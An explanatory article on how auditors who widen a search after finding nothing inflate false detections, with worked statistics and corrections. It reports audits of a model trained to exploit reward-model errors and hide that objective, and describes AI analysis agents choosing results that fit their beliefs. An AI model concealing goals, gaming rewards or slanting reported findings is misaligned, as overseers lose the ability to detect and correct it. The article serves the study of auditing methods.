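# Unplanned widening of the search in AI audits, and how it produces false detections

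## What does it mean for an auditor to widen a search without a plan?

In an AI audit, auditors investigate whether an AI model has an undesired behaviour, objective or internal property. They may question the model, read its training data, or examine its internal computation. Often they know only roughly what they are looking for, and even less about where it would show up. Such a search can easily find nothing, and the auditors then have to choose whether to stop or look somewhere else.

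Looking somewhere else is often sensible. It becomes a problem if the auditor finds something in the new search and reports it as though nothing else had been tested, because the finding is then weaker evidence than it seems. Statisticians have long studied similar practices, but this one has no established name in AI auditing. It can be described as "unplanned widening", or as "self-granted escalation" because auditors give themselves permission, partway through, to search more than they had planned.

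### An audit with a known answer

In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, in which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues describe a "blind auditing game" that shows what auditors do in practice. A "red team" trained a version of the chatbot model Claude 3.5 Haiku to have a hidden objective. Four other teams, who knew nothing about the objective or the training, then had a few days to work out what was wrong with the model.

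The objective concerned reward models, which are AIs that score a chatbot's answers in imitation of human judges. Developers commonly train chatbots to earn high scores from them. The red team wrote fictional documents describing 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They trained the chatbot on these documents, and then trained it to exploit 47 of the errors. The chatbot also exploited the other five, which the red team took as evidence that it had learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models, and not only the specific behaviours it was trained on. They also trained it not to reveal this objective when questioned.

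Three of the four teams found the objective. They had the model's weights and a sample of its training data, and they took 1.5, 10 and 31 researcher-hours to reach the decisive clue. The fourth team could only send the model messages, and it failed after more than 70 hours. Anthropic's shorter account, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance and warns that a real flaw may not come with a small set of documents that explains it.

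Even the fastest team, a single researcher, went through almost 200 of the model's internal features before finding the telling one. The researcher had typed in a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and looked at the features it activated, and this was the second such sentence the researcher had tried. Other teams followed leads that went nowhere. Two looked into the model's belief that the year was 2025, and some looked for coded messages in the atomic numbers and population figures that the model kept including in its answers. Marks and colleagues mention a few of these dead ends and say that they leave out the rest.

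This searching doesn't weaken the result, because the feature led to documents that anyone could read and the red team already knew the answer. In an ordinary audit nobody knows the answer in advance, so to judge a finding, readers need to know how many places the auditor looked.

### What auditors search

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers and transforms them, layer by layer, until it can predict the next word. The intermediate numbers are the model's activations. An auditor searches them for a pattern that corresponds to the property in question. One tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to tell from the activations alone whether, say, the model is answering honestly. Training a probe usually takes labelled examples, so the auditor must already suspect something specific.

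A sparse autoencoder requires less of the auditor, because it splits the activations into a large number of candidate features that the auditor can browse for anything that looks wrong. Many of these features are active on some recognisable kind of text. The autoencoder that Marks and colleagues used in their follow-up experiments had a million features for a single layer. An auditor can also turn a feature up or down, which researchers call steering, and see whether the model's answers change.

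Other auditors use behavioural prompts, inputs meant to bring out the suspected conduct, without examining the model's internals. One of the more productive prompts in the game started the model's answer with a fake private note about what it should remember not to mention. In 11 per cent of samples, the model continued the note by mentioning reward models or the training method that uses them.

AI systems now do some of this work. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and had an AI investigator examine them with various tools. The investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 58 per cent with a tool that generated many varied prompts for the model to complete as raw text. Sparse autoencoders helped little. In each run the investigator wrote 25,000 tokens (word fragments)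 and then offered ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. This scoring is fair when every model has a hidden behaviour, but for a model with no hidden behaviour, the ten guesses would be ten chances of a false accusation.

### Why finding nothing settles so little

Statistical tests quantify the results of such searches. Suppose an auditor suspects that a model praises a certain company whenever users ask about phones, and that ordinary models praise it in 10 per cent of their answers to such questions. The null hypothesis is that the audited model praises the company at the same rate as ordinary models. The auditor sends the model twenty prompts about phones and counts the answers that praise the company.

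The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, if the null hypothesis and all the other assumptions behind the calculation are true. For five or more praising answers out of twenty, it is about 4.3 per cent if the answers are independent. By convention, many researchers treat a p-value at or below a threshold of 5 per cent as worth reporting. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that researchers are supposed to fix the threshold in advance and keep it whatever the data look like. Here, a detection requires at least five praising answers.

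Suppose the suspicion is correct, and the model praises the company in 25 per cent of its answers. A test's power is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size. Here, twenty prompts will yield five or more praising answers about 59 per cent of the time, so roughly two audits in five would miss the habit. A null result, a search in which nothing passes the threshold, does not by itself show that the model has no such habit. The model may have shown the habit too rarely in this sample, or it may have a different one that questions about phones would never reveal.

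That is a respectable reason to keep looking, and any account of unplanned widening has to leave room for it.

### The definition

A family is a group of related tests that an auditor searches together, such as all the features in one layer or all the prompts on one theme. The boundaries of a family are partly a matter of choice, and the auditor should set them before seeing any results. Otherwise, the auditor can always present tests added later as part of the original search.

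Unplanned widening means adding families after a null result when no plan made beforehand provided for it. For it to produce a misleading detection, three things have to happen:

1. The auditor searches what the plan named, and nothing passes the threshold.
2. Having seen this, the auditor decides to search further families.
3. The auditor later claims a detection, and states its strength as if the added search had not taken place.

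The overstatement in the claim can be a p-value calculated for one family, or a confident sentence in a summary that mentions only the successful search.

Greenland and colleagues point out that a p-value tests every assumption used to compute it, including the assumption that intermediate results did not determine which analyses the researcher would present. An auditor who widens the search after a null result and then reports only the hit has broken that assumption. Even if the arithmetic is correct, the p-value may be small because of this selective reporting rather than anything about the model.

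### What it is not

Planned and unplanned widening can look the same from outside. The FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft guideline for drug trials that change course partway, counts a change as "prospectively planned" only if the protocol specified it before the trial began. The sponsor has to state when the interim analyses will happen, what kind of change may follow, what rule is expected to govern the decision, and how the final analysis will work. An auditor can do the equivalent by fixing in advance the trigger for widening, the families to add, and an error budget, meaning the total chance of a false detection that the auditor will accept across the whole search. Two auditors could search the same eight families in the same order and get the same hit, though one widened without a plan and the other had agreed beforehand to spread a single error budget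 over all eight.

Widening a search is also different from collecting more data for the same test. Sending twenty more prompts about phones makes a habit easier to see if it exists, while moving on to cars or banks tests new questions and adds no evidence about phones. Collecting more data can still mislead. According to the FDA draft, a trial that changes its target size in response to the effect seen so far can more than double its rate of false positives if the analysis ignores the change. This needs a different correction from widening, because it involves repeated looks at one question instead of single looks at many.

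An auditor can add searches after a null result without misleading anyone, as long as the report labels them as exploration and discloses both the null result and the late decision. Marks and colleagues, for example, propose that a model stores information about its assistant character at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and they caution in a footnote that they thought of this only after noticing a suspicious feature there. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) report in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* that their prompting methods failed to expose the hidden objective in a rebuilt version of the game's model, so they turned to its internal features and found one that was active when the model exploited the supposed errors. *Reproducibility* (2025), a paper on AI governance, calls a hypothesis that a researcher forms or improves in the light of new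 data postdiction. Postdiction is a normal part of research, but it inflates false positives when readers take it for prediction. The paper recommends preregistration, a dated public record of hypotheses and methods, so that reviewers can tell the two apart.

Fraud requires an intention to deceive, and unplanned widening does not. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) makes the point about a neighbouring field, where researchers study AI agents much as psychologists study people: they can work through the many possible versions of an experiment "intentionally or inadvertently" until the result they want appears. An auditor may sincerely believe that the failed searches have no bearing on the successful one. There is some reason to think that honest mistakes of this kind are common. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant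 results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found widespread misunderstanding in every group, statisticians and teachers of methodology included. Those studies mostly asked people to interpret results put in front of them, so they are only indirect evidence about how people search. Still, someone who reads a p-value as the probability that a finding is wrong will hardly see why earlier failures should matter. (In the related problem of forking paths, the auditor may have run only one analysis.)

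### Two borderline cases

Suppose an audit plan includes the sentence "investigate further if needed", and an auditor who finds nothing cites it to justify investigating further. This is still unplanned widening, because the sentence does not specify which result would trigger a further search, which families that search would cover, or how much of the error budget it would use. Any widening would comply with it. The FDA draft calls for a clear description of the anticipated rule in every case.

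A plan need not make the decision automatic. Under the same draft, sponsors may depart from the anticipated rule if the statistical method stays valid when they do, and they should fully specify beforehand every option from which they may later select. An audit plan could likewise list seven further families, divide the error budget among all eight, and let the auditor judge which of the seven to open. The widening would count as planned even though it involved plenty of discretion.

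In the other case, the auditor reports the null result to a supervisor, asks permission to search seven more families, and gets it. The escalation is no longer self-granted in the ordinary sense, which may matter a good deal for accountability. But approval doesn't change the strength of the evidence, because the supervisor also decided after the null result and because of it. Similarly, the FDA draft classes a change to a drug trial's protocol as unplanned if unexpected interim results prompted it, even when an independent monitoring committee proposes the change. The same reasoning applies to model audits because it depends on when someone made the decision and what they had seen by then.

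Hiding the result from the supervisor does not help much either. If the auditor asks for permission only when a search has failed, the supervisor can infer the result from the request. If the supervisor had ordered all eight searches at the outset, this problem would not arise, but the auditor would still have to account for all eight families in the final claim.

### One family planned, seven added

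For example, an auditor plans to search one family, the features in a single layer of a model, for signs of a hidden objective. The threshold is strict enough that, if the model has no such objective, there is only a 5 per cent chance that any feature in the layer will pass. None does. The plan does not cover this outcome, so the auditor searches seven more layers, each with the same 5 per cent chance of a false detection, and a feature in one of them passes. The auditor's report describes that feature and its layer, quotes the 5 per cent, and omits the other layers. The same could happen if the auditor added seven themes of behavioural prompts instead of seven layers.

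Every statement in such a report could be true. The feature did pass, and the chance of a false detection in a search of one layer is 5 per cent. But the auditor searched eight layers, so the chance of at least one false detection was considerably higher, and the auditor would have written much the same report whichever added layer had produced it.

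## How much does widening the search raise the chance of a false detection?

The auditor who searched eight layers and quoted a 5 per cent chance of a false detection greatly understated the risk. If the layers are independent, meaning that a false hit in one doesn't change the chance of a false hit in another, the chance of at least one false hit was about 34 per cent.

### The familywise error rate

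That 34 per cent is a familywise error rate, which is the probability of at least one false detection among all the tests considered. The name is slightly awkward here because the rate covers all eight families together.

The easiest way to derive it is to ask how often a clean model, one without the property, gets through the whole search with no hit. Call the chance of a false detection in one family α. A clean model gets through one family with probability 1 − α, and through k independent families with probability (1 − α) multiplied by itself k times. In every other case there is at least one false detection, so:

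familywise error rate = 1 − (1 − α)^k

With α at 0.05, testing one family carries a 5 per cent chance of a false detection. The chance of at least one false detection rises to about 34 per cent for eight families (1 − 0.95^8) and 64 per cent for twenty. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) states that twenty independent tests with no real effect to find will produce one significant result on average. This is consistent with the 64 per cent figure because some searches produce two or three false detections and 36 per cent produce none.

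The number k has to include every family the auditor was prepared to search. Suppose the auditor finds a hit in the third family and stops, but would otherwise have carried on to the eighth. Then k is 8, because a clean model had eight chances to produce a hit, even though the auditor searched only three families.

In unplanned widening, the auditor adds the seven other families after the planned one has produced no detection, so only the added families can still produce a false detection. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.95^7, or 30 per cent, which is six times the 5 per cent in the auditor's report.

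### When the families overlap

The tests in a real family are rarely independent. Each layer of a language model works on the output of the layer before, so an oddity in the test data that causes a false hit in one layer may well cause another in the next. False hits are therefore concentrated in fewer audits, and the chance that an audit has at least one falls below 34 per cent. If all eight layers always gave the same answer, the chance would be 5 per cent, the same as for searching one layer.

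Dependence between families can also raise the familywise error rate. If false hits in different families never occurred in the same audit, the eight chances would add up to 40 per cent, which is the worst case. Adding the chances counts an audit with two false hits twice, so the sum can overstate the familywise error rate but never understate it. The rate therefore can't exceed kα, however the families depend on each other. For twenty families this bound reaches 100 per cent and is no longer informative.

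Simulations from psychology show how much overlap matters in practice. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) simulated 15,000 experiments that compared groups of 20 observations from the same distribution, so there was no real difference to find. They counted how often a researcher with some freedom in the analysis would get at least one p-value below 0.05.

| What the simulated researcher could do | Experiments with a false positive |
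|---|---|
| A. Test either of two correlated outcomes, or their average | 9.5% |
| B. Add 10 observations per group if the first test failed | 7.7% |
| C. Adjust for gender, or for its interaction with the treatment | 11.7% |
| D. Run three conditions and report any two, or all three | 12.6% |
| A and B | 14.4% |
| A, B and C | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

The first row involves three tests. The formula would give 14.3 per cent if they were independent, but the two outcomes had a correlation of 0.5 and the third test used their average, so the rate was 9.5 per cent.

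The false-positive rate in the last row is much higher than the first four rows would suggest. Four independent families with those error rates would produce a false positive about 36 per cent of the time. The actual figure was 61 per cent because the choices multiply. The researcher can test each outcome at each sample size, with each adjustment and each set of conditions. Crossing every option with every other would make 72 analyses, which overlap so heavily that together they produce a false positive about as often as 18 independent tests. An auditor's choices can multiply just as quickly. Searching eight layers, each with three thresholds and two sets of prompts, makes 48 searches.

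The 61 per cent applies to a researcher who uses all four freedoms and reports whatever works, so it doesn't estimate how many published findings are false. To show that the problem isn't confined to simulations, Simmons and colleagues also ran a real experiment with 20 students and analysed the data flexibly. They found that students who listened to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger, by date of birth, than those who listened to another song, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.040).

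In *Psychology's Renaissance*, the same three psychologists (Nelson, Simmons and Simonsohn, 2017) later argued that most failed studies in their field had not been left in a file drawer, as was usually assumed. Researchers had published them after further analysis turned up something significant, and had left out the analyses that failed. They cite a survey in which about 65 per cent of psychologists admitted leaving out an outcome measure when they reported a study. Unplanned widening leaves a similar gap when an audit is published without the results from the seven other layers.

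### How likely is a hit to be right?

The familywise error rate applies only to models that don't have the behaviour. When an audit reports a hit, readers want to know how likely it is that the model has the behaviour. That also depends on how common the behaviour is and how often the searches find it when it is present. The numbers below are illustrative.

Suppose 10 per cent of models have the behaviour, the planned family flags 60 per cent of those models, and all eight families together flag 80 per cent. Suppose also that each family falsely flags 5 per cent of clean models, independently of the others. Of 1,000 audits, 100 would be on models with the behaviour and 900 on clean ones.

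1. The auditors search the planned family. It flags 60 models with the behaviour and 45 clean ones (5 per cent of 900). A hit at this stage is right in 60 cases out of 105, or 57 per cent.
2. The planned family finds nothing in the other 895 models. Of these, 40 have the behaviour and 855 are clean. The null result has therefore lowered the probability of the behaviour from 10 per cent to 40 in 895, or 4.5 per cent.
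3. The auditors widen the search on all 895. The seven added families flag 20 more of the models with the behaviour, which brings the total to 80. They also flag 30 per cent of the 855 clean models, about 258.
4. A hit that appears only after widening is right in 20 cases out of 278, or 7 per cent.

The odds form of Bayes' theorem gives the same result and separates the evidence from the starting odds. The odds that the model has the behaviour after a result equal the starting odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the result if the model has the behaviour, divided by its probability if the model is clean. For a hit in the planned family, the ratio is 0.60/0.05, or 12, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into 12 to 9.

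The ratio for a null result in the planned family is 0.40/0.95, about 0.42. The ratio for a later hit in the added families is 0.50/0.30, about 1.7, because those families catch half of the remaining 40 models and falsely flag 30 per cent of the clean ones. Their product is about 0.7, which is below 1, so in this example the null result and the late hit together are slight evidence that the model is clean. The probability falls from 10 per cent to 4.5 per cent after the null result, then rises to 7 per cent after the hit.

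The drop from 57 to 7 per cent has two causes, the added families and the earlier null result. If the auditors had started with the added families, with the original 10 per cent prior and the same detection rates, about 16 per cent of their hits would have been right. The null result accounts for the rest of the drop.

These figures depend more on how common the behaviour is than on how well the added families detect it. Even if the added families caught all 40 of the models that the planned one missed, a late hit would be right only 13 per cent of the time, because the 258 false hits would remain. If half of all models had the behaviour, a hit in the planned family would be right 92 per cent of the time and a late hit 41 per cent. The calculation also treats all hits alike, although one that passes the threshold by a huge margin deserves more weight than one that barely passes.

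### A formula for the lost evidence

Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, give a general formula for this loss. Their subject is the ease with which generative AI produces convincing but false scientific results, though the part about selection applies to any search. Let q be the probability of a convincing result when the effect is real, γ the probability that a single analysis gives a convincing result when it isn't, and m the effective number of independent analyses. If there is also no leakage, meaning that the answers haven't found their way into the analysis, then:

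likelihood ratio = q / (1 − (1 − γ)^m)

The denominator of the likelihood ratio is again the familywise error rate, with γ in place of α and m in place of k. In their illustrative example, q is 0.9 and γ is 1 in 50, so one analysis has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 × 50, or 45. With 20 effective analyses, the denominator rises from 0.02 to about 0.33, and the ratio falls to about 2.7. A reader who started at 10 per cent would end at 83 per cent with one analysis, but at 23 per cent with 20.

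After about 35 analyses, a convincing result turns up half the time even when there is nothing to find. As m grows further, the ratio falls towards q, which is never more than 1, so a convincing result no longer supports the claim.

The formula holds q fixed while m grows, which makes audits look slightly worse than they are, because a wider search also catches more of the real cases. In the eight-family example, suppose an auditor reports that one of the eight families produced a hit, without saying which. The likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.34, or about 2.4, and such a report is right 21 per cent of the time. This is higher than the 7 per cent for a hit known to have come late, because some of these hits came from the planned family.

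In practice m is hard to determine. Kamitani and Shirakawa concede that it has no unique value unless someone can list every analysis that might have been tried. They recommend disclosing an auditable record of the analyses run and treating any single value of m as a lower bound.

### Why the biggest effect looks bigger than it is

A wide search also exaggerates the size of the effects it finds. Suppose an auditor tests how often a model praises a certain company, using eight themes with twenty prompts each. If the model is ordinary and praises the company in 10 per cent of its answers, each theme produces two praising answers on average, but the highest count among the eight averages about four, or 20 per cent. An auditor who reports only the top theme will typically report about twice the true rate.

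The auditor counted correctly but chose the theme because its count was high, and themes with high counts are mostly those where chance pushed the count up. Twenty new prompts on the same theme would produce about two praising answers.

Estimates of real effects can also be too high. Suppose the model does praise the company 25 per cent of the time, and the threshold is still five answers out of twenty. Audits that find four or fewer such answers report nothing. Those that find five or more average 6.3, so they correctly report a detection but overestimate the rate, at 31 per cent on average.

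The distortion grows slowly as the search widens. Kamitani and Shirakawa calculate how far above the average the best of many null results typically lies, in standard deviations, the usual measure of chance variation. The best of 100 independent results lies about 2.3 standard deviations above the average, the best of 1,000 about 3.1, and the best of a million, the number of features Marks and colleagues' autoencoder had for a single layer, about 4.8. A result that would be very surprising for a feature the auditor had named in advance can be ordinary for the best feature found in a search that large.

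### Three standard corrections

Statisticians have several ways to set a threshold that accounts for the size of the search. Suppose eight families yield one p-value each: 0.001, 0.008, 0.021, 0.024, 0.043, 0.21, 0.48 and 0.77. Five are below 0.05.

With the **Bonferroni correction**, the auditor divides α by the number of tests and reports only the results at or below the quotient. For eight tests the threshold is 0.05/8, or 0.00625, and only the first result meets it. By the bound kα, the chance of any false detection across the eight tests is then at most 0.05. This holds whatever the dependence between the tests, so the auditor needs to know only how many there were.

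The Bonferroni correction is simple, but it reduces power. With the stricter threshold, the auditor counting praise for the company would need seven praising answers out of twenty instead of five, and the chance of detecting a habit of praising the company in 25 per cent of answers would fall from 59 per cent to 21 per cent. Some of this loss is unnecessary when tests overlap. *Nonparametric relevance-shifted multiple testing procedures for the analysis of high-dimensional multivariate data* attributes the excess caution partly to the correction's failure to use the correlation between variables.

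It also describes a refinement by Holm, which compares the smallest p-value with α/8, the next with α/7 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Here the second value, 0.008, is slightly above 0.05/7, so Holm's method also leaves one result. It improves very little on Bonferroni when only a few of many variables have real effects, which is usually the case when auditors are looking for one hidden behaviour.

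**Benjamini–Hochberg.** This method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among the findings reported. *A web application for the design of multi-arm clinical trials* gives the rule, which for eight tests works as follows:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the first with 1 × α/8, the second with 2 × α/8, and so on up to the eighth with α.
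3. Find the last one in the list that is at or below its threshold.
4. Report that result and every result before it.

The first four thresholds are 0.00625, 0.0125, 0.01875 and 0.025. The fourth p-value, 0.024, is the last one below its threshold, so the first four results remain significant. They include the third, even though its p-value, 0.021, is above its threshold.

The auditor needs all the p-values here, including the unimpressive ones, and some idea of how the tests depend on each other. The standard guarantee covers independent tests and some forms of positive dependence. A stricter version, Benjamini–Yekutieli, covers arbitrary dependence by dividing every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/8, about 2.7. Only the first result would then remain significant.

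Krishnamachari recommends Benjamini–Hochberg, which controls the false discovery rate, for researchers who run many tests and want to say which ones found something. It suits an auditor drawing up a list of suspicious features for colleagues to examine, since a few false entries do little harm. Controlling the familywise error rate is better when an accusation rests on a single hit. If the model is completely clean, every finding is false, so the two rates are the same.

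In *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, Gong and Wen (2026) tested which kinds of automatic prompt edits were associated with better or worse language model performance on five kinds of reasoning task. Of their 60 tests, 11 had p-values below 0.05, where chance alone would produce three on average. Only two of the 11 remained significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction for multiple tests. Gong and Wen presented those two as confirmatory and labelled the other patterns exploratory.

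The third method, **permutation of the maximum**, simulates the search instead of using the formula. Suppose the auditor has activations from the audited model and from an ordinary one, each labelled with its source, and scores every feature by how strongly it separates the two.

1. Run the whole search and note the highest score.
2. Shuffle the labels at random, which destroys any real link between activations and models.
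3. Run the whole search again on the shuffled data, all eight families included, and note the highest score anywhere.
4. Repeat this many times, say 999.
5. Count the shuffled searches whose highest score was at least as high as the real one, add 1, and divide by 1,000. If there were 20 of them, the corrected p-value is 0.021.

*Large-scale directed network inference with multivariate transfer entropy and hierarchical statistical testing* explains why the highest score from each search is enough. At least one test exceeds a threshold exactly when the highest score does, so controlling the highest score controls the familywise error rate. Shuffling the labels preserves the correlations between features, so the method doesn't over-correct for overlapping tests as Bonferroni does. Westfall and Young's more refined version also corrects the lower-ranked results, comparing each with the maximum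 over itself and the results below it. *Pathway-based approach using hierarchical components of rare variants to analyze multiple phenotypes* applies this version to genetics.

The auditor doesn't have to count the tests or model their dependence, but does have to be able to repeat the search exactly, abandoned families and settings included. Shuffling must also be legitimate, in the sense that the labels would be interchangeable if there were no real difference. And the scores need a common scale, or the family with the largest numbers will supply the maximum every time. An auditor who shuffles the labels only within the layer that produced the hit corrects for the features in that layer and ignores the other seven layers. (Running the search on a control model is a related check.)

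All three corrections fail if the auditor leaves out part of the search. Bonferroni with a count of one is no correction at all.

### A search whose size was counted

Particle physicists routinely report two figures for a possible detection, one that ignores the size of the search and one that allows for it. In 2015 the ATLAS experiment at CERN's Large Hadron Collider recorded more photon pairs than expected with a combined mass of around 750 GeV (gigaelectronvolts, a unit physicists use for both energy and mass). A new particle decaying into two photons would produce such an excess.

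The ATLAS Collaboration's *Search for resonances in diphoton events at √s=13 TeV* (2016) gave the excess a local significance of 3.9 standard deviations, calculated as if the physicists had looked only at that mass and width of peak. They had searched masses from 200 to 2,000 GeV and widths up to 10 per cent of the mass. Allowing for this range reduced the significance to 2.1 standard deviations, which is called the global significance. ATLAS's *High-mass di-photon resonances* (2016) puts the chance of a fluke at about 1 in 10,000 for the local figure and 1 in 50 for the global one. On these rounded odds, the estimated chance of a fluke is 200 times higher when the full search is taken into account.

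To get the global figure, the physicists simulated many experiments with no new particle. They searched the full range of masses and widths in each one and recorded the smallest p-value, then compared the real p-value with those smallest values. This is the same idea as permuting the maximum, but with simulated data instead of shuffled labels.

CMS, a second experiment at the collider, also found its largest excess near 750 GeV. *Physics at the LHC Run-2 and Beyond* (2016), a lecture for physics students, reports that this excess had a local significance of 3.4 and a global significance of 1.6, and says the two experiments' results prompted intense activity among theorists.

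By August 2016 ATLAS had a new dataset four times the size of its 2015 one. It found no large excess at the same mass and width, and concluded that the 2015 excess had probably been a statistical fluctuation. *Search for a high mass diphoton resonance using the ATLAS detector* (2016) also reports a reanalysis of the 2015 data, which reduced the original excess somewhat, to 3.4 standard deviations, and moved it to 730 GeV. CMS found nothing near 750 GeV in its new data either. *Search for high-mass diphoton resonances in proton-proton collisions at 13 TeV* (2016) reports that the largest excess in those data was at 620 GeV, with a local significance of 2.4 or 2.7 standard deviations depending on the type of particle assumed. Once the physicists allowed for the range they had searched, the significance fell below 1 standard deviation.

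The 2016 data were so informative because physicists now had only one mass to test. *Physics at the LHC Run-2 and Beyond* explains that setting the 2015 data aside and testing only 750 GeV in the 2016 data removes the need for any correction. The similar excess at CMS didn't remove that need, because the physicists were still counting the results that had drawn their attention to 750 GeV.

According to the lecture, even the global figure overstated the evidence. It allowed for every mass and width in one analysis, but the two experiments were also looking for many other kinds of particle, and any of those searches could have produced the year's surprise. The lecturer thinks this larger correction is hard or impossible to estimate thoroughly.

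## Can the problem arise when nobody was fishing for a result?

Bonferroni and other standard corrections adjust for the number of tests the auditor ran, so an auditor who ran only one test would seem to have nothing to correct.

Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that p-values can be misleading even when researchers weren't "fishing", which means trying one comparison after another until something turns out significant. They think most researchers don't fish. They regret having used the word, because it sounds like an accusation, and because researchers who know they ran a single test conclude that the criticism can't apply to them.

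### The argument

1. A p-value is a claim about data that the researcher didn't get, because it is a probability across all the datasets that the study could have produced if there were no real effect.
2. That probability depends on what the researcher would have done with the other possible datasets. The usual calculation assumes the same test every time.
3. Researchers who haven't fixed their analysis beforehand settle its details after seeing the data. With different data they would have excluded different people or compared different groups, and they would have had good reasons for doing so.
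4. Some of those other analyses would also have produced significant results. The chance of reaching significance by one route or another is therefore above 5 per cent, even though the researcher only ever takes one route.

Researchers who face this criticism usually reply that they ran only one analysis on the data they had. Gelman and Loken believe them, but point out that a p-value has its usual meaning only if the researchers chose the analysis in advance, and running only one doesn't show that they did.

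Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, give a numerical example. An analyst can report either of two analyses, and reports the first with probability 1 − p, where p is its p-value. The analyst will almost certainly report it if p is 0.01 and probably won't if p is 0.9. If there is no real effect, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the analyst reports the first analysis half the time. Its p-value is below 0.05 in 5 per cent of datasets, and the analyst reports it in 97.5 per cent of those on average. The first analysis is therefore both significant and reported in 4.875 per cent of all datasets. Dividing by one half gives a false-positive rate of 9.75 per cent when the analyst reports that analysis. A mild preference for better-looking results nearly doubled the error rate, even though the analyst reported only one test and calculated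 it correctly.

### Red and pink shirts

One of Gelman and Loken's examples is a 2013 psychology paper by Beall and Tracy, which reported that women at peak fertility were three times more likely to wear red or pink shirts than women at other points in their menstrual cycles. The data came from 100 volunteers on the internet and 24 college students. When Gelman first criticised the paper, Beall and Tracy replied that they had run the studies to test one specific hypothesis from earlier research. Gelman and Loken accept this account and list what the hypothesis left open.

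- **The colours.** Beall and Tracy combined red and pink. A difference in red alone or in pink alone would have fitted their theory too.
- **The days.** They defined peak fertility as days 6 to 14 of the cycle and compared those days with all the others. They called this standard practice, but a US government health site gives days 10 to 17. Another paper in the same journal that year, by Durante and colleagues, compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and dropped the rest. If many women had worn red in the first days of their cycles, Beall and Tracy could have cited the same precedent and dropped those days as well.
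- **The participants.** Nine of the 24 students didn't meet the study's own rule about the time since their last period, but Beall and Tracy kept them in. They excluded 31 per cent of all participants because their answers weren't precise or confident enough.
- **The two samples.** The pattern appeared in both. Had it appeared only among the students, or only among the older volunteers, the difference in age would have offered an explanation.

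Three choices of colour, two sets of days and three ways of using the samples already make 18 analyses. Because they overlap, the false-positive rate would be lower than for 18 independent tests, but still well above 5 per cent if any of them could have become the main result.

Gelman and Loken have only circumstantial evidence that Beall and Tracy would have analysed other data differently. Durante's team worked from a similar theory with similar methods, made different choices, and also found a significant result, with opposite effects in single and married women. Gelman and Loken don't say that the shirt hypothesis is false, but they guess that a replication with a fixed analysis would have about a 5 per cent chance of reaching significance, which is what chance alone would give.

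They also describe how Nosek, Spies and Motyl checked their own finding in this way. The team had found a large and significant relationship between political attitudes and performance on a perceptual task. Before publishing, they collected a large new sample and analysed it by rules they had fixed in advance. The new study would have had a better than 99 per cent chance of detecting the effect if the first estimate had been right, but it found no significant effect (p = 0.59).

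### One follow-up test in an audit

Suppose an auditor records conversations with the audited model and with an ordinary one, and plans to search a single layer for features that separate the two. No feature passes the threshold, but one comes close, and it is most active when users mention their health. The auditor goes back to the recorded conversations about health and tests whether the audited model evades more questions in them than the ordinary model. It does, with a p-value of 0.03. The auditor reports that the model is evasive about health and adds, truthfully, that this was the only follow-up test.

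A different near miss would have led to a different test:

| The near miss is most active on | The follow-up it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Requests for code | Count the security flaws in the model's code |
| Dates | Compare answers to users who mention different years |
| Company names | Count the answers that praise each company |
| Users' opinions | Count how often the model agrees with the user |
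| Questions about the model itself | Count the answers that deny having goals |

Any of these follow-ups would have seemed the obvious next step. Suppose there were ten, independent of each other, and the near miss always led the auditor to the one with the smallest p-value. Running that single test would then produce a false detection 40 per cent of the time, the same rate as running all ten and reporting the best. If the near miss carried no information about how the follow-up would turn out, the rate would stay at 5 per cent. The real figure is probably in between, because the auditor looked for evasion in the same conversations that had made the feature look unusual.

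Testing the follow-up on new conversations would largely solve this problem. If the auditor collects them only after deciding what to test and how to score it, the follow-up has a 5 per cent chance of a false detection, whichever near miss suggested it. The auditor still has to count the planned search, so the chance of a false detection somewhere in the audit is up to 9.75 per cent. But the auditor doesn't have to count the follow-ups that other near misses would have suggested, because the new conversations played no part in choosing the follow-up.

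Gelman and Loken say that multiplicity would not be a huge problem with large real differences, large samples and accurate measurements. An auditor who finds that the model evades every question about health therefore has little reason to worry about forking paths, but one who finds slightly more evasion than usual in a few dozen conversations should worry.

### Opposed beliefs and the same data

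The analyses that a human researcher might have run usually leave no record. AI agents can log everything they try, which allowed Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, to observe how the analyses diverged. Their agents, language models that write and run their own analysis code, studied four questions: how immigration affects support for the welfare state, whether coffee is good or bad for health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass index.

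Each agent received a short statement of belief on one side of its question and an instruction to analyse the data rigorously, but no instruction to reach a particular result. There were 20 agents on each side of each question, 160 in all. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, with all its earlier results in view, and then chose one of its 100 models as its main finding.

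In the first round, the two sides got nearly identical results on all four questions. The gap between them then grew steadily as they tried different kinds of analysis. It grew again at the end, because the agents chose final models that suited their beliefs better than their round-ten models did on average.

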